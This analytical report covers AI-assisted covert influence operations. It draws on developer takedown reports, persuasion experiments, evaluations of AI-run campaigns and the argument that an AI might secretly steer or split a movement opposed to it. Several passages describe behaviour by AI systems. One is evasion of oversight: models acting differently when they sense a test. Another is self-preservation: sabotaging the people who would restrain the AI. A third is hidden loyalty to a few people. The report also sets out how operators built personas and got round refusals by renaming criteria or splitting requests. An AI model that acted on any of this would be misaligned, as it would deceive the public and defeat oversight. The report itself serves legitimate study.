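A third company was preparing to work on both sides of a different conflict. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it tied to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The operator had Claude write posts in four languages for invented people, some supporting Iran's government and others opposing it. Anthropic also found more than 255 synthetic accounts. It suggested that such posts might help fake accounts win the trust of people under surveillance. In a leaked brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported on in 2023, S2T had offered fake accounts for getting into private WhatsApp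 and Telegram groups.

That would serve the oldest motive for controlled opposition, which is to find out who the dissidents are. But S2T's project was still a pilot. The account names that Anthropic published came from artificial training data, and Anthropic did not think anyone had used them in a real operation.

### How much AI agents do alone

US officials told the *New York Times* that state-backed groups in China and Iran had also used AI agents built on Chinese open-weight models. The agents reportedly opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled in the profiles and coordinated the messages. Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had described a similar change in August 2026. It said operators had built AI into systems that could produce, adapt and distribute content with "minimal human intervention", a development it called "technically significant".

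If AI agents can open accounts by themselves, an operator no longer needs to buy accounts or pay staff to create them. In the case with the most public detail, IntelEye bought its accounts and found that nine in ten did not work, so that case does not show agents opening accounts themselves.

Two Six Technologies, an American contractor that tracks foreign influence campaigns, found fewer posts and little sign of new AI-made accounts. The company sells this kind of monitoring and would probably benefit from alarm, which makes its reassuring finding a little more credible. But fewer posts could also mean that operators have become more selective, and a monitoring firm is most likely to miss the well-made accounts.

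Almost 400 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state, describe a more ambitious system. The software would collect people's social media posts, build psychological profiles from them and produce messages through personas that adapt to each target. GoLaxy had gathered information on more than 100 members of the US Congress. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published an account of the documents in August 2025. GoLaxy denied having built a network of bots.

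The GoLaxy papers are good evidence of the company's plans but weak evidence of what its system could do, since suppliers tend to exaggerate. Anthropic could compare one supplier's promises with its results in Malaysia. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul company, advertised a "military-grade" AI platform for political operations. It had loaded voter records for all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and its dashboards recorded millions of likes and views. Anthropic could not verify those figures. It found about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news outlet, but no evidence that the material had spread among real users.

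### A copy of a real activist

In the operation linked to the MEK, the exiled Iranian opposition group, the operator impersonated a real activist to people in the activist's own contact list. Most personas are strangers to the people they talk to. The operator copied the activist's personal Telegram account and had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. The operator then told Claude in Persian that it was now this man, and used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, they did not realise the account was AI-assisted.

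This is the strongest observed evidence that AI can sustain a credible persona, but it has limits. People who know someone may notice mistakes in an imitation, but they also have less reason to check who he is. The operator relied on trust that the activist had earned, much as the Polish security service used WiN's name. A contact who became suspicious might have stopped replying. It is also unclear how long the conversations lasted, so they may not show that the imitation would remain convincing through weeks of questioning.

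The operation also scraped more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. It built psychological dossiers on dozens of individuals from 51,944 archived messages. The impersonating accounts once sent the same invented news headline to more than 30 contacts simultaneously.

At least four of the people involved worked for media outlets of the MEK's political wing. They wanted to strengthen the MEK against its rivals in the opposition, especially supporters of the Pahlavi family, which ruled Iran until 1979. At first, they avoided naming the MEK on their Instagram accounts. They also replaced the protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the MEK's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom".

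The MEK opposes Iran's government, so this was not controlled opposition, but the operation hid which opponent was speaking. A government could use the same method to impersonate one of its own critics. Anthropic describes the operation as recruiting inside Iran, but its findings concern conversations and profiles and do not cover whether anyone joined.

A China-based operator used Claude for work that resembles a handler's. The operator sought people in Syria with access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army and offered to pay for reports on those units. The operator knew no Arabic, so over several days Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies. Playing an Arabic-speaking expert, Claude also checked the messages for mistakes in dialect and military vocabulary. Secret services once needed officers who could pass in a foreign community, but this operator tried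 to use Claude instead. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

### Borrowed human-rights groups

An operator whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates ran a campaign about Sudan's civil war and the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. Many critics of the UAE say it backs one side in the war, and it regards the Brotherhood as an enemy. The operator had given Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and a file of standing instructions whose stated aim was to dismantle the Brotherhood worldwide.

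The campaign had about 300 fake influencer accounts, and the operator paid for the network that amplified its material. An internal report called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset". The operator copied a Swiss organisation and also used the identity of a real Sudanese human-rights group. Claude helped write testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, under a rule that neither speech should mention the Emirates. It also helped compile files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on UN investigators who had criticised Emirati conduct in Sudan.

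Anthropic is inconsistent about what happened to the testimony. In its overview of trends, it lists ghost-written testimony delivered at a live session of the council, but in its account of this case, it says it cannot confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience. The second statement is safer to rely on because it is more cautious and more specific.

If the speeches went ahead, real people with a plausible claim to speak for Sudanese victims would have read words written for one of the parties to the war. This is closer to controlled opposition than posting from fake accounts is, because anyone who checked the speakers' identities would have found real people. However, there would have been only two speeches, and Anthropic found no evidence that the operator gained control of the organisations whose names it had used.

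### False fronts with real staff

OpenAI published two reports on front groups in 2026. The first, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, is about the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars such as Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama. It also published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably and Western countries critically.

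OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site attributed one article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. Outsiders could easily confirm the fraud. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that the site also listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

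Little of this work involved ChatGPT. Operators in Russia used it mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute's articles, which they had not generated with OpenAI's models. Investigators found the rest of the operation through those posts. Some people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences and in submissions to publications. OpenAI could not tell whether they knew about the operators in Russia.

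In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* revealed a front group that had gone further in recruiting people. The Social Research Center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, was a persona, and OpenAI named the Russian operation behind the centre "Dark Clark". *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the operators discussed staff wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that they probably controlled the centre. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that the local employees apparently did their research in good faith and wrote much of what the centre published.

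This case offers the best evidence among the AI-assisted cases of operators recruiting and directing real people. But the operators paid them salaries, and employees hired to do research are easier to direct than members of a political movement. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, which gave OpenAI an unusually clear view of the operation. Darren Linvill, who had studied the Internet Research Agency's accounts, told NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that the shortcut had helped get the operators caught.

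The operation also produced fakes. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it circulated an audio clip in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. The clip may have been an attempt to make the protests worse, but there is no good evidence that it changed them.

Its widest success came from a forged email. The operators claimed they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Some people honour Bandera as a Ukrainian nationalist leader, and others revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian newspaper reported that one school had held such an event. After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's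 admirers from entering the country.

OpenAI put the operation in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it had given, because a politician responded to a hoax that did not require AI. The rating is weak evidence of the research centre's own influence, and OpenAI warned that the operators had also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

A Russian operator in the Central African Republic also had real staff. It supplied scripts to Radio Lengo Songo, a station created in 2017 by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. The operator used Claude to help write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to score the journalists' articles and recommend whom to keep or dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on. Claude refused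 to name real people as militants, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources.

The station reached listeners every day on FM radio. Its Russian operator had more control over it than the Internet Research Agency ever had over an American protest group. But Wagner had set up the station years before the operator started using Claude, so AI doesn't explain how it got its audience.

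### How far the operations reached

OpenAI's October report also covered an Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", whose operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish the journalists' articles and draft emails offering them to editors. About a dozen real outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. NPR cites an NBC News finding that the *Middle East Monitor*, a British website, had run at least 21 articles by four of the fake journalists.

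The same operators also wrote batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two. Since the operators and the AI model were the same, the difference probably came largely from the editors and their existing readers.

The table lists the eleven AI-assisted operations from these reports that have a Breakout rating. Where an operation has more than one, the table gives the highest.

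| Operation | Breakout category | How investigators found or traced it |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark, Latin America | Five | Operators' reports to superiors, written with ChatGPT |
| Bogus Bylines, fake journalists | Four | ChatGPT accounts used for articles and pitches |
| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | Four | Tip from researchers who track Wagner |
| International Burke Institute | Three, lower end | Promotional posts written with ChatGPT |
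| UAE-directed network | Three | Anthropic's internal investigation |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Three | Anthropic's internal investigation |
| Fake news for supporters of Bangladesh's Awami League | Three | Anthropic's internal investigation |
| LKM's news sites | Two | Anthropic's work on operations in the region |
| MEK-linked operation | Two | Anthropic's internal investigation |
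| Malaysian election platform | Two | Anthropic's internal detection |
| Kenyan pro-government posts | One | Tip from OpenAI |

Of the operations Anthropic rated, only the top three clearly reached mainstream audiences. In a fourth case, which Anthropic did not rate, people used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media, and at least some of it went on air. All four depended on established outlets. The Burke Institute operation may also have reached a mainstream audience, since its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers each, though subscribers can be fake.

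None of these operations built a lasting movement. The closest to organised groups were the research centre's paid staff, a radio station and the MEK, which had existed for decades before anyone there used Claude. The absence of a lasting movement is only limited evidence about what AI could do, because AI developers interrupted several operations early. LKM's sites had been running for just over a year, while the Dutch security service had two decades to develop its communist party.

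### What operators use AI for

In the first five cases OpenAI published, in 2024, operators used AI mostly to write and translate short texts. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* notes that none rated above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who created the scale and was by then an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could increase the volume of content and improve translation but did not solve the problem of getting it to people in a credible way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) still described operators who added AI to their existing methods, sometimes combining several models.

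By 2026 some operators had given AI a larger role. Files of stored instructions, like those in the MEK-linked operation, let people produce content without coordinating or even knowing one another. That could limit what each insider can reveal, though the files also give investigators a written record of the plan.

Some operations also needed very few people. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, and scheduled YouTube videos. Other operators used Claude for office work such as writing manuals, staff contracts and campaign plans. The savings in labour are clearer than any gains in influence. In October 2026 OpenAI still thought the two operations it had just exposed closely resembled complex operations from before AI.

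Linvill saw a larger benefit in the Iranian case. He thought AI had helped the operators write English that editors accepted as authentic, which would have been much harder a few years earlier. Better prose may therefore help operators get past editors and reach audiences they couldn't build themselves.

Developers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel ones, so the higher ratings in 2026 do not measure how much AI has increased the reach of influence operations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI counts 30 covert operations exposed in two and a half years. OpenAI found that those using real media outlets tended to reach further than those using fake accounts. The 30 include China-linked accounts that posted about American data centres.

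### What the developers cannot see

AI developers lose track of content once it leaves their service, and they see only the part of an operation that uses their own models. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI could study the promotional posts but had to examine the website from outside. Developers therefore need to share information. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI warned Anthropic about an operator who kept returning to ChatGPT, and Anthropic then found related activity on Claude.

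Outsiders can rarely check a developer's evidence, because the prompts are private. Developers also benefit from looking vigilant. Some findings have support from independent sources, such as the real authors' original articles, the Peruvian newspaper report and the work of the researchers who track Wagner. The link between the UAE campaign and Emirati officials depends much more on Anthropic's reading of its own records.

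The biggest gap concerns open-weight models. No developer could have read IntelEye's prompts if the company ran DeepSeek on its own computers, and the same is true of the campaigns that US officials attributed to China and Iran. The most independent AI agents in the 2026 reports appear in these cases. That may be because open-weight models are easier to modify, or because operators with the most to hide avoid services that keep logs. If OpenAI and Anthropic catch fewer operations, that would not show that fewer exist, because operators may have moved to models that nobody else can monitor.

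## Experiments on AI persuasion and AI-run campaigns

Experiments can provide the comparison that reports on real operations usually lack. They can also test predictions, such as the detailed one that 22 researchers published in *Science* in January 2026.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes swarms of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions in real time, work across platforms and need little human oversight. One operator could run thousands of personas.

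Schroeder and colleagues emphasise false consensus more than any other harm. If people hear the same opinion from many voices that seem independent, they may conclude that most others hold it and adjust their own views. The researchers also think that AI swarms could keep communities apart by giving each its own version of events, which is closer to running both sides of a conflict.

Parts of this argument rest on data. Language models had changed deep-seated beliefs in laboratory conversations and had written falsehoods that readers rated as more human-like than those written by people. The claim that a swarm could shift public opinion outside the laboratory is an inference from those findings, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims". They also mention trends that could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified news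 outlets.

They treat the Internet Research Agency's lack of measurable effect on Twitter users as an example of the limits of human staff that AI could overcome. But the agency may have had little effect because tweets from strangers rarely change minds, in which case more and better tweets would not help much.

### Persuading one stranger

The strongest evidence concerns private text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were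 talking to a person. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
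| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, averaged eight hours of paid research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues later let 43 of them practise against the AI model that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters improved by about 1 point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

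AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI models write short messages at human speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

A covert persona that typed 294 words in a second would obviously not be human. Slowing the AI down led participants to rate it 7.5 points more human-like, but reduced its persuasive effect by nearly a third. An AI persona that has to pass as human may therefore be about as persuasive as a well-prepared debater, which is still a great deal of skill for an operator to get cheaply. A swarm might also recover the lost volume by dividing the arguments among several personas, but these experiments had only one persuader in each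 conversation.

Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. A persona could apparently invent facts without losing much trust, at least over 15 minutes.

### From opinions to actions

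The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it after talking to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, participants who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

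For recruitment, the share of participants who donated at all is more relevant than how much they gave. That share was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and the rest of AI's lead came from larger donations. Donating part of a pound that a researcher has just provided is also much easier than spending a day at a protest.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, found that conversations with AI led people to sign petitions and give money. But a conversation's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour, and the fact-heavy style that changed opinions most was less effective at prompting action. The big shifts in opinion are therefore a poor guide to how many people an AI persona could mobilise.

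Most of the shift in opinion also fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reported an earlier set of trials, found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

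An AI persona inside a movement could renew its influence by talking to members every week. It is an open question whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people get used to them.

### Getting people to listen

Members of the public can ignore an argument that paid participants in a study have to listen to. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. A campaign needs both, but most persuasion trials measure acceptance among people who have already agreed to receive the message.

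The same limit applies to comparisons with advertising, because a chatbot needs people to write back, while an advertisement can reach someone who is waiting for a video to start. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

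People may also withdraw once they notice someone is trying to persuade them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in Britain and the United States found persuasive outreach less acceptable and felt it threatened their freedom. It also made people in Britain less willing to take part. The American estimate was similar but not quite statistically significant.

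Trust might overcome some of this reluctance. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. The experiments did not test the kind of trust that the operator in the MEK-linked case exploited by impersonating a real activist to that activist's contacts.

### Hidden steering and commitment

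Schroeder and colleagues predict that AI personas could embed themselves in communities and gradually shift the discussion. A persona would have to be careful to stay hidden, because a suggestion strong enough to change a decision is easier to remember when members later ask who proposed it. Milder suggestions might go unnoticed but change nothing.

Some political personas hide who they are but argue openly, as the Internet Research Agency's Heart of Texas page did. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments resemble this situation more closely, so applying their results to such personas requires less caution. Participants did not know whether they were talking to AI, but they could see that their partner was arguing for a position. The large effects in those trials are therefore weaker evidence about a persona that steers a group through quiet suggestions.

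Building a committed group may be harder than shifting opinions. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI model to either strengthen or weaken people's existing views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident. This suggests that AI conversations are better suited to discouraging a real opposition than to producing the convinced members a fake one would need. It does not prove that AI cannot inspire commitment, because people who already feel sure may have little room to become surer.

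### Anthropic's tests of whole campaigns

Running a campaign also means creating accounts, deciding whom to approach and recovering when a platform bans those accounts. Anthropic built a test of these skills before it launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the model's system card, the developer's report on its safety tests, the model worked as an AI agent on simulated social media platforms and had to run a campaign from start to finish despite moderators and opposing accounts.

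In one scenario, the model had to use fake grassroots accounts to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it had to find and inflame divisions between groups of citizens. Anthropic wanted to measure ability separately from willingness, so it used a version of the model with less of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

Each scenario had 70 success criteria. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the results, Mythos Preview met 59.5 per cent of them in the voting scenario and 42.1 per cent in the polarisation scenario. An older model, Opus 4.6, met 54.4 and 33.7 per cent. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most steps, and outside evaluators agreed. The model could not manage personas and networks effectively without help, and an operator would need those skills most to build a movement.

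Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Mythos Preview did so only when its results from the two scenarios are averaged (50.8 per cent).

Anthropic then revised the test for a later model, Opus 5. In the new version, the model runs a simulated campaign lasting several weeks. It can create or acquire accounts, and must deal with bans and limits on how often it can post. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two names for the same underlying model, reports the median score from eight attempts at the hardest level. These results again come from versions with reduced refusal training.

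| Model | Voting scenario, out of 32 | Polarisation scenario, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

These numbers are not comparable with the percentages for Mythos Preview because the scoring changed. But progress on the revised test was fast. Mythos 5.1 came close to the maximum about three months after the release of Mythos 5.

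Its score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its higher danger level for manipulation. A model reaches that level if it can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over a long period without the target noticing. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test was no longer hard enough to distinguish between strong models, and because Claude simulated the people targeted in the campaign.

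The second reason is more serious for controlled opposition. Claude may react to a message much as another copy of Claude expects, and a simulated user has no friends to ask about a suspicious new acquaintance. The scores are good evidence that a recent model can handle the routine work of a campaign with little help, but weak evidence that real people would trust its personas for weeks.

### What the refusals show

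The fully trained versions of these models refused to run the campaigns. This offers some protection, but both scenarios plainly broke Anthropic's rules, which made the requests unusually easy to recognise. A real operator can split the work into requests that look harmless, and LKM got Claude to rewrite thousands of articles.

Other tests show that persistent requests can weaken a model's refusals. In longer conversations designed to get help with election abuse, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately 90 per cent of the time. When one user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities, the model kept refusing to write the list, but while refusing it described how someone could make one.

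Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of a newer model, Mythos 5.2, which were separate from the campaign test. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it saw the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A refusal in an obvious simulation is therefore limited evidence of what the same model would do in a real campaign.

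Refusals matter even less if the operator has an open-weight model with weak safeguards. The results from the versions with reduced refusal training are a better guide to that case. However, they come from some of the strongest models available, and an open-weight model would probably do somewhat worse.

### A simulated campaign with ten AI agents

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) studied how several AI agents work together, whereas Anthropic tested one model at a time. The team, based mainly at the University of Southern California, built a simulated social network with 50 AI agents. Ten were campaigners who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 American election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's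 views and half leaned against them.

The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they held a private discussion every five rounds, and a separate AI agent turned their suggestions into a shared plan. Nobody told the campaigners how to coordinate. The researchers ran each condition three times, with 50 rounds per run.

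| Measure | Goal only | Goal and teammates | Shared planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to one another | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Share of possible links between campaigners that existed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Overlap in the posts that pairs of campaigners re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Average re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
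| Average comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

The AI campaigners boosted one another almost as much when they simply knew who their teammates were as when they planned regularly. One campaigner's stated reason for reposting a message was that several teammates had already engaged with it. An operator might therefore need to supply only a goal and a list of the teammates' accounts.

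The effect on the audience was smaller. Ordinary users re-shared more campaign posts but did not comment more, and the campaign did not reach a more varied group of users. The hashtag appeared in 54 per cent of original posts when the campaigners planned together and 42 per cent when they had only a goal, but these figures include the campaigners' own posts. Users who already leaned towards the campaign adopted the hashtag quickly, while the others needed more exposure.

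Three runs per condition are too few to be sure about small differences. Orlando and colleagues report strong statistical significance for some measures, such as overlap in re-shared posts, but they treat each pair of campaigners as a separate observation. Pairs from the same run share members and a history, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that the team later repeated the simulation with 500 AI agents and got consistent results. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that such coordination was "already technically possible" but stressed that the study was only a simulation. The experiment shows that AI agents can coordinate on a simple shared goal, but a hashtag spreading among simulated users is weak evidence about whether real people would follow.

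### Steps that these experiments leave untested

None of these experiments tried to recruit organisers. The nearest results are the donations and petitions, which ask for a few minutes or a few pence, while an organiser may give up evenings for years and risk arrest. Organisers are also rare, which makes the question expensive to study. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would become an organiser anyway, and that contact with an AI persona doubled this to two in 1,000. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference:

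n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500 per group, so the trial would need about 47,000 people, almost seven times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues had. It would also have to follow them for months.

No one tested whether AI personas can hold a group together, either. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, each participant had short conversations with one persuader at a time. Members of a group compare notes and invite one another to meet. They may also expect a fellow member they have known for several months to appear on a video call at least once.

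The simulations largely leave out the infighting that occurs in real movements. The ten campaigners in the USC study all wanted the same thing, and their comments to one another became friendlier as they coordinated more. The obstacles in Anthropic's simulation were mainly bans, posting limits and opposing accounts. A persona in a real group might have to survive a leadership contest, a split over tactics or an accusation that it works for the police. Undercover officers often coped by getting on with every faction. An AI model might be good at that too, but a persona that agrees with everybody would struggle to steer anyone.

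No experiment had one operator lead two opposed groups at once. Anthropic's polarisation scenario comes closest, because the model writes different messages for different parts of society, but it can make two groups angrier at each other without either following its instructions. The USC agents campaigned for a single candidate. An operator running two opposed groups of such agents would have to keep each group from learning about the other, as the Soviet GPU did with its fifty cover stories. Otherwise, the agents might start promoting their supposed enemies.

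This gap exists partly because researchers cannot ethically take over a real political movement in secret to test whether it can be done. They could, however, ask groups of volunteers to plan a mock campaign over several weeks, with a hidden AI participant in half the groups pushing for a particular decision. Comparing the groups' decisions would show how often the AI participant changed one, and the volunteers could then try to guess who it was. They would agree to possible deception beforehand and learn the details afterwards. But volunteers who expect deception would be more suspicious than most activists, and they would have much less to lose by following bad advice.

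## Whether an AI system would do this for its own ends

A model that can run an influence campaign when instructed may never start one by itself. To do so, it would need a goal of its own, meaning an outcome that its behaviour keeps steering towards although nobody assigned it. Having a goal in this sense does not require feelings. Some people who worry about AI suspect that such a system would have reason to interfere with those who want to restrain it, by dividing them, discrediting them or diverting them into efforts that don't threaten it.

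### The argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent with almost any final goal would benefit from a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping its goals unchanged and gathering resources. Campaigns to slow, retrain or switch off AI systems threaten all of these aims, so a system with nearly any lasting goal would do better if those campaigns failed.

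Getting from there to controlled opposition takes several more steps:

1. The system has a goal that its developers did not intend, and the goal extends well beyond the task at hand.
2. The system works out that organised human opposition threatens that goal.
3. It concludes that secretly steering the opposition would work better than the alternatives, including doing nothing.
4. Enough copies of the system act on this conclusion, for long enough, without the developer noticing.

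Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the research funder Open Philanthropy, came close to the third step in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that a very large number of AI systems with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity if they all tried to. He said they might recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises. But recruiting allies is different from secretly running one's opponents, and Karnofsky did not claim that AI would found the movement against itself.

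The claim that an AI system would secretly create opposition movements for its own ends is an extrapolation. Its main support is that secret services found the method useful, and an AI system could share some of their motives. A tame campaign for AI safety would take volunteers and donations that might have gone to a tougher one, and a violent campaign would make critics of AI look dangerous.

### Reasons to doubt it

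The argument's first step may be wrong. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's idea. He found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to favour choices that left less to chance, kept its desires intact and gave it more choices later. He found no similar tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, and thought his results gave at best weak support to the fear of catastrophe. A defender of the argument could reply that a system under tight restrictions has few choices left, so even Gallow's agent would have some reason to resist the restrictions. But a slight tendency of this kind doesn't show that a system would plan to found a campaign group.

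Such a plan also requires long-term goals. If training has taught a system to care only about finishing its current task, a movement that takes two years to produce results is of no use to it. Training on longer tasks might lead a system to plan further ahead, though nobody has shown that such training produces political ambitions.

Another difficulty is that a developer runs a model as many separate copies, each busy with its own conversation or task, and replaces the model within months. Defenders of the argument answer that copies could act alike without any contact because they share the same training. That might be enough to bias their advice consistently, but to follow up with an activist whom another copy had befriended the week before, a copy would need shared notes, which somebody could find.

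There are also easier ways to gain influence. A system that writes its developer's code or advises a minister is already much closer to the decisions it would want to change. But developers have the most reason to monitor those roles, and they may watch a quarrel among campaigners far less closely.

The hardest objection to answer is that movements escape the control of people who try to steer them, as the tsarist police learned from Father Gapon. An AI operator would face a further problem, because a movement against AI teaches its members to be suspicious of AI. The best reply is the weaker claim that an AI system might split or discredit a group, which takes much less control than leading one, as the FBI's operation against William Albertson showed. Sabotage of that kind is a different accusation from an AI system running its own opposition, and a more plausible one.

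### Loyalty to a few people

Some AI systems might have a secret goal because a person put it there. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They note that seizing or holding a country takes soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom can refuse an order or warn others. If AI systems did these people's work, a small group would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

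Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario they call secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users and the law while covertly advancing the interests of a few people. They think leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk. The head of a company whose AI systems already do most of the research could tell those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Governments and armies might then adopt the models without knowing about the loyalty.

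Their report is about coups, but the same reasoning applies to secret political manipulation, where human helpers have also leaked information. Campaigners against an AI company might use the company's own model to draft their letters and compare strategies. If the model were secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, it could favour the plans least likely to succeed. Every member of the group would be sincere, and the advice would look like ordinary caution.

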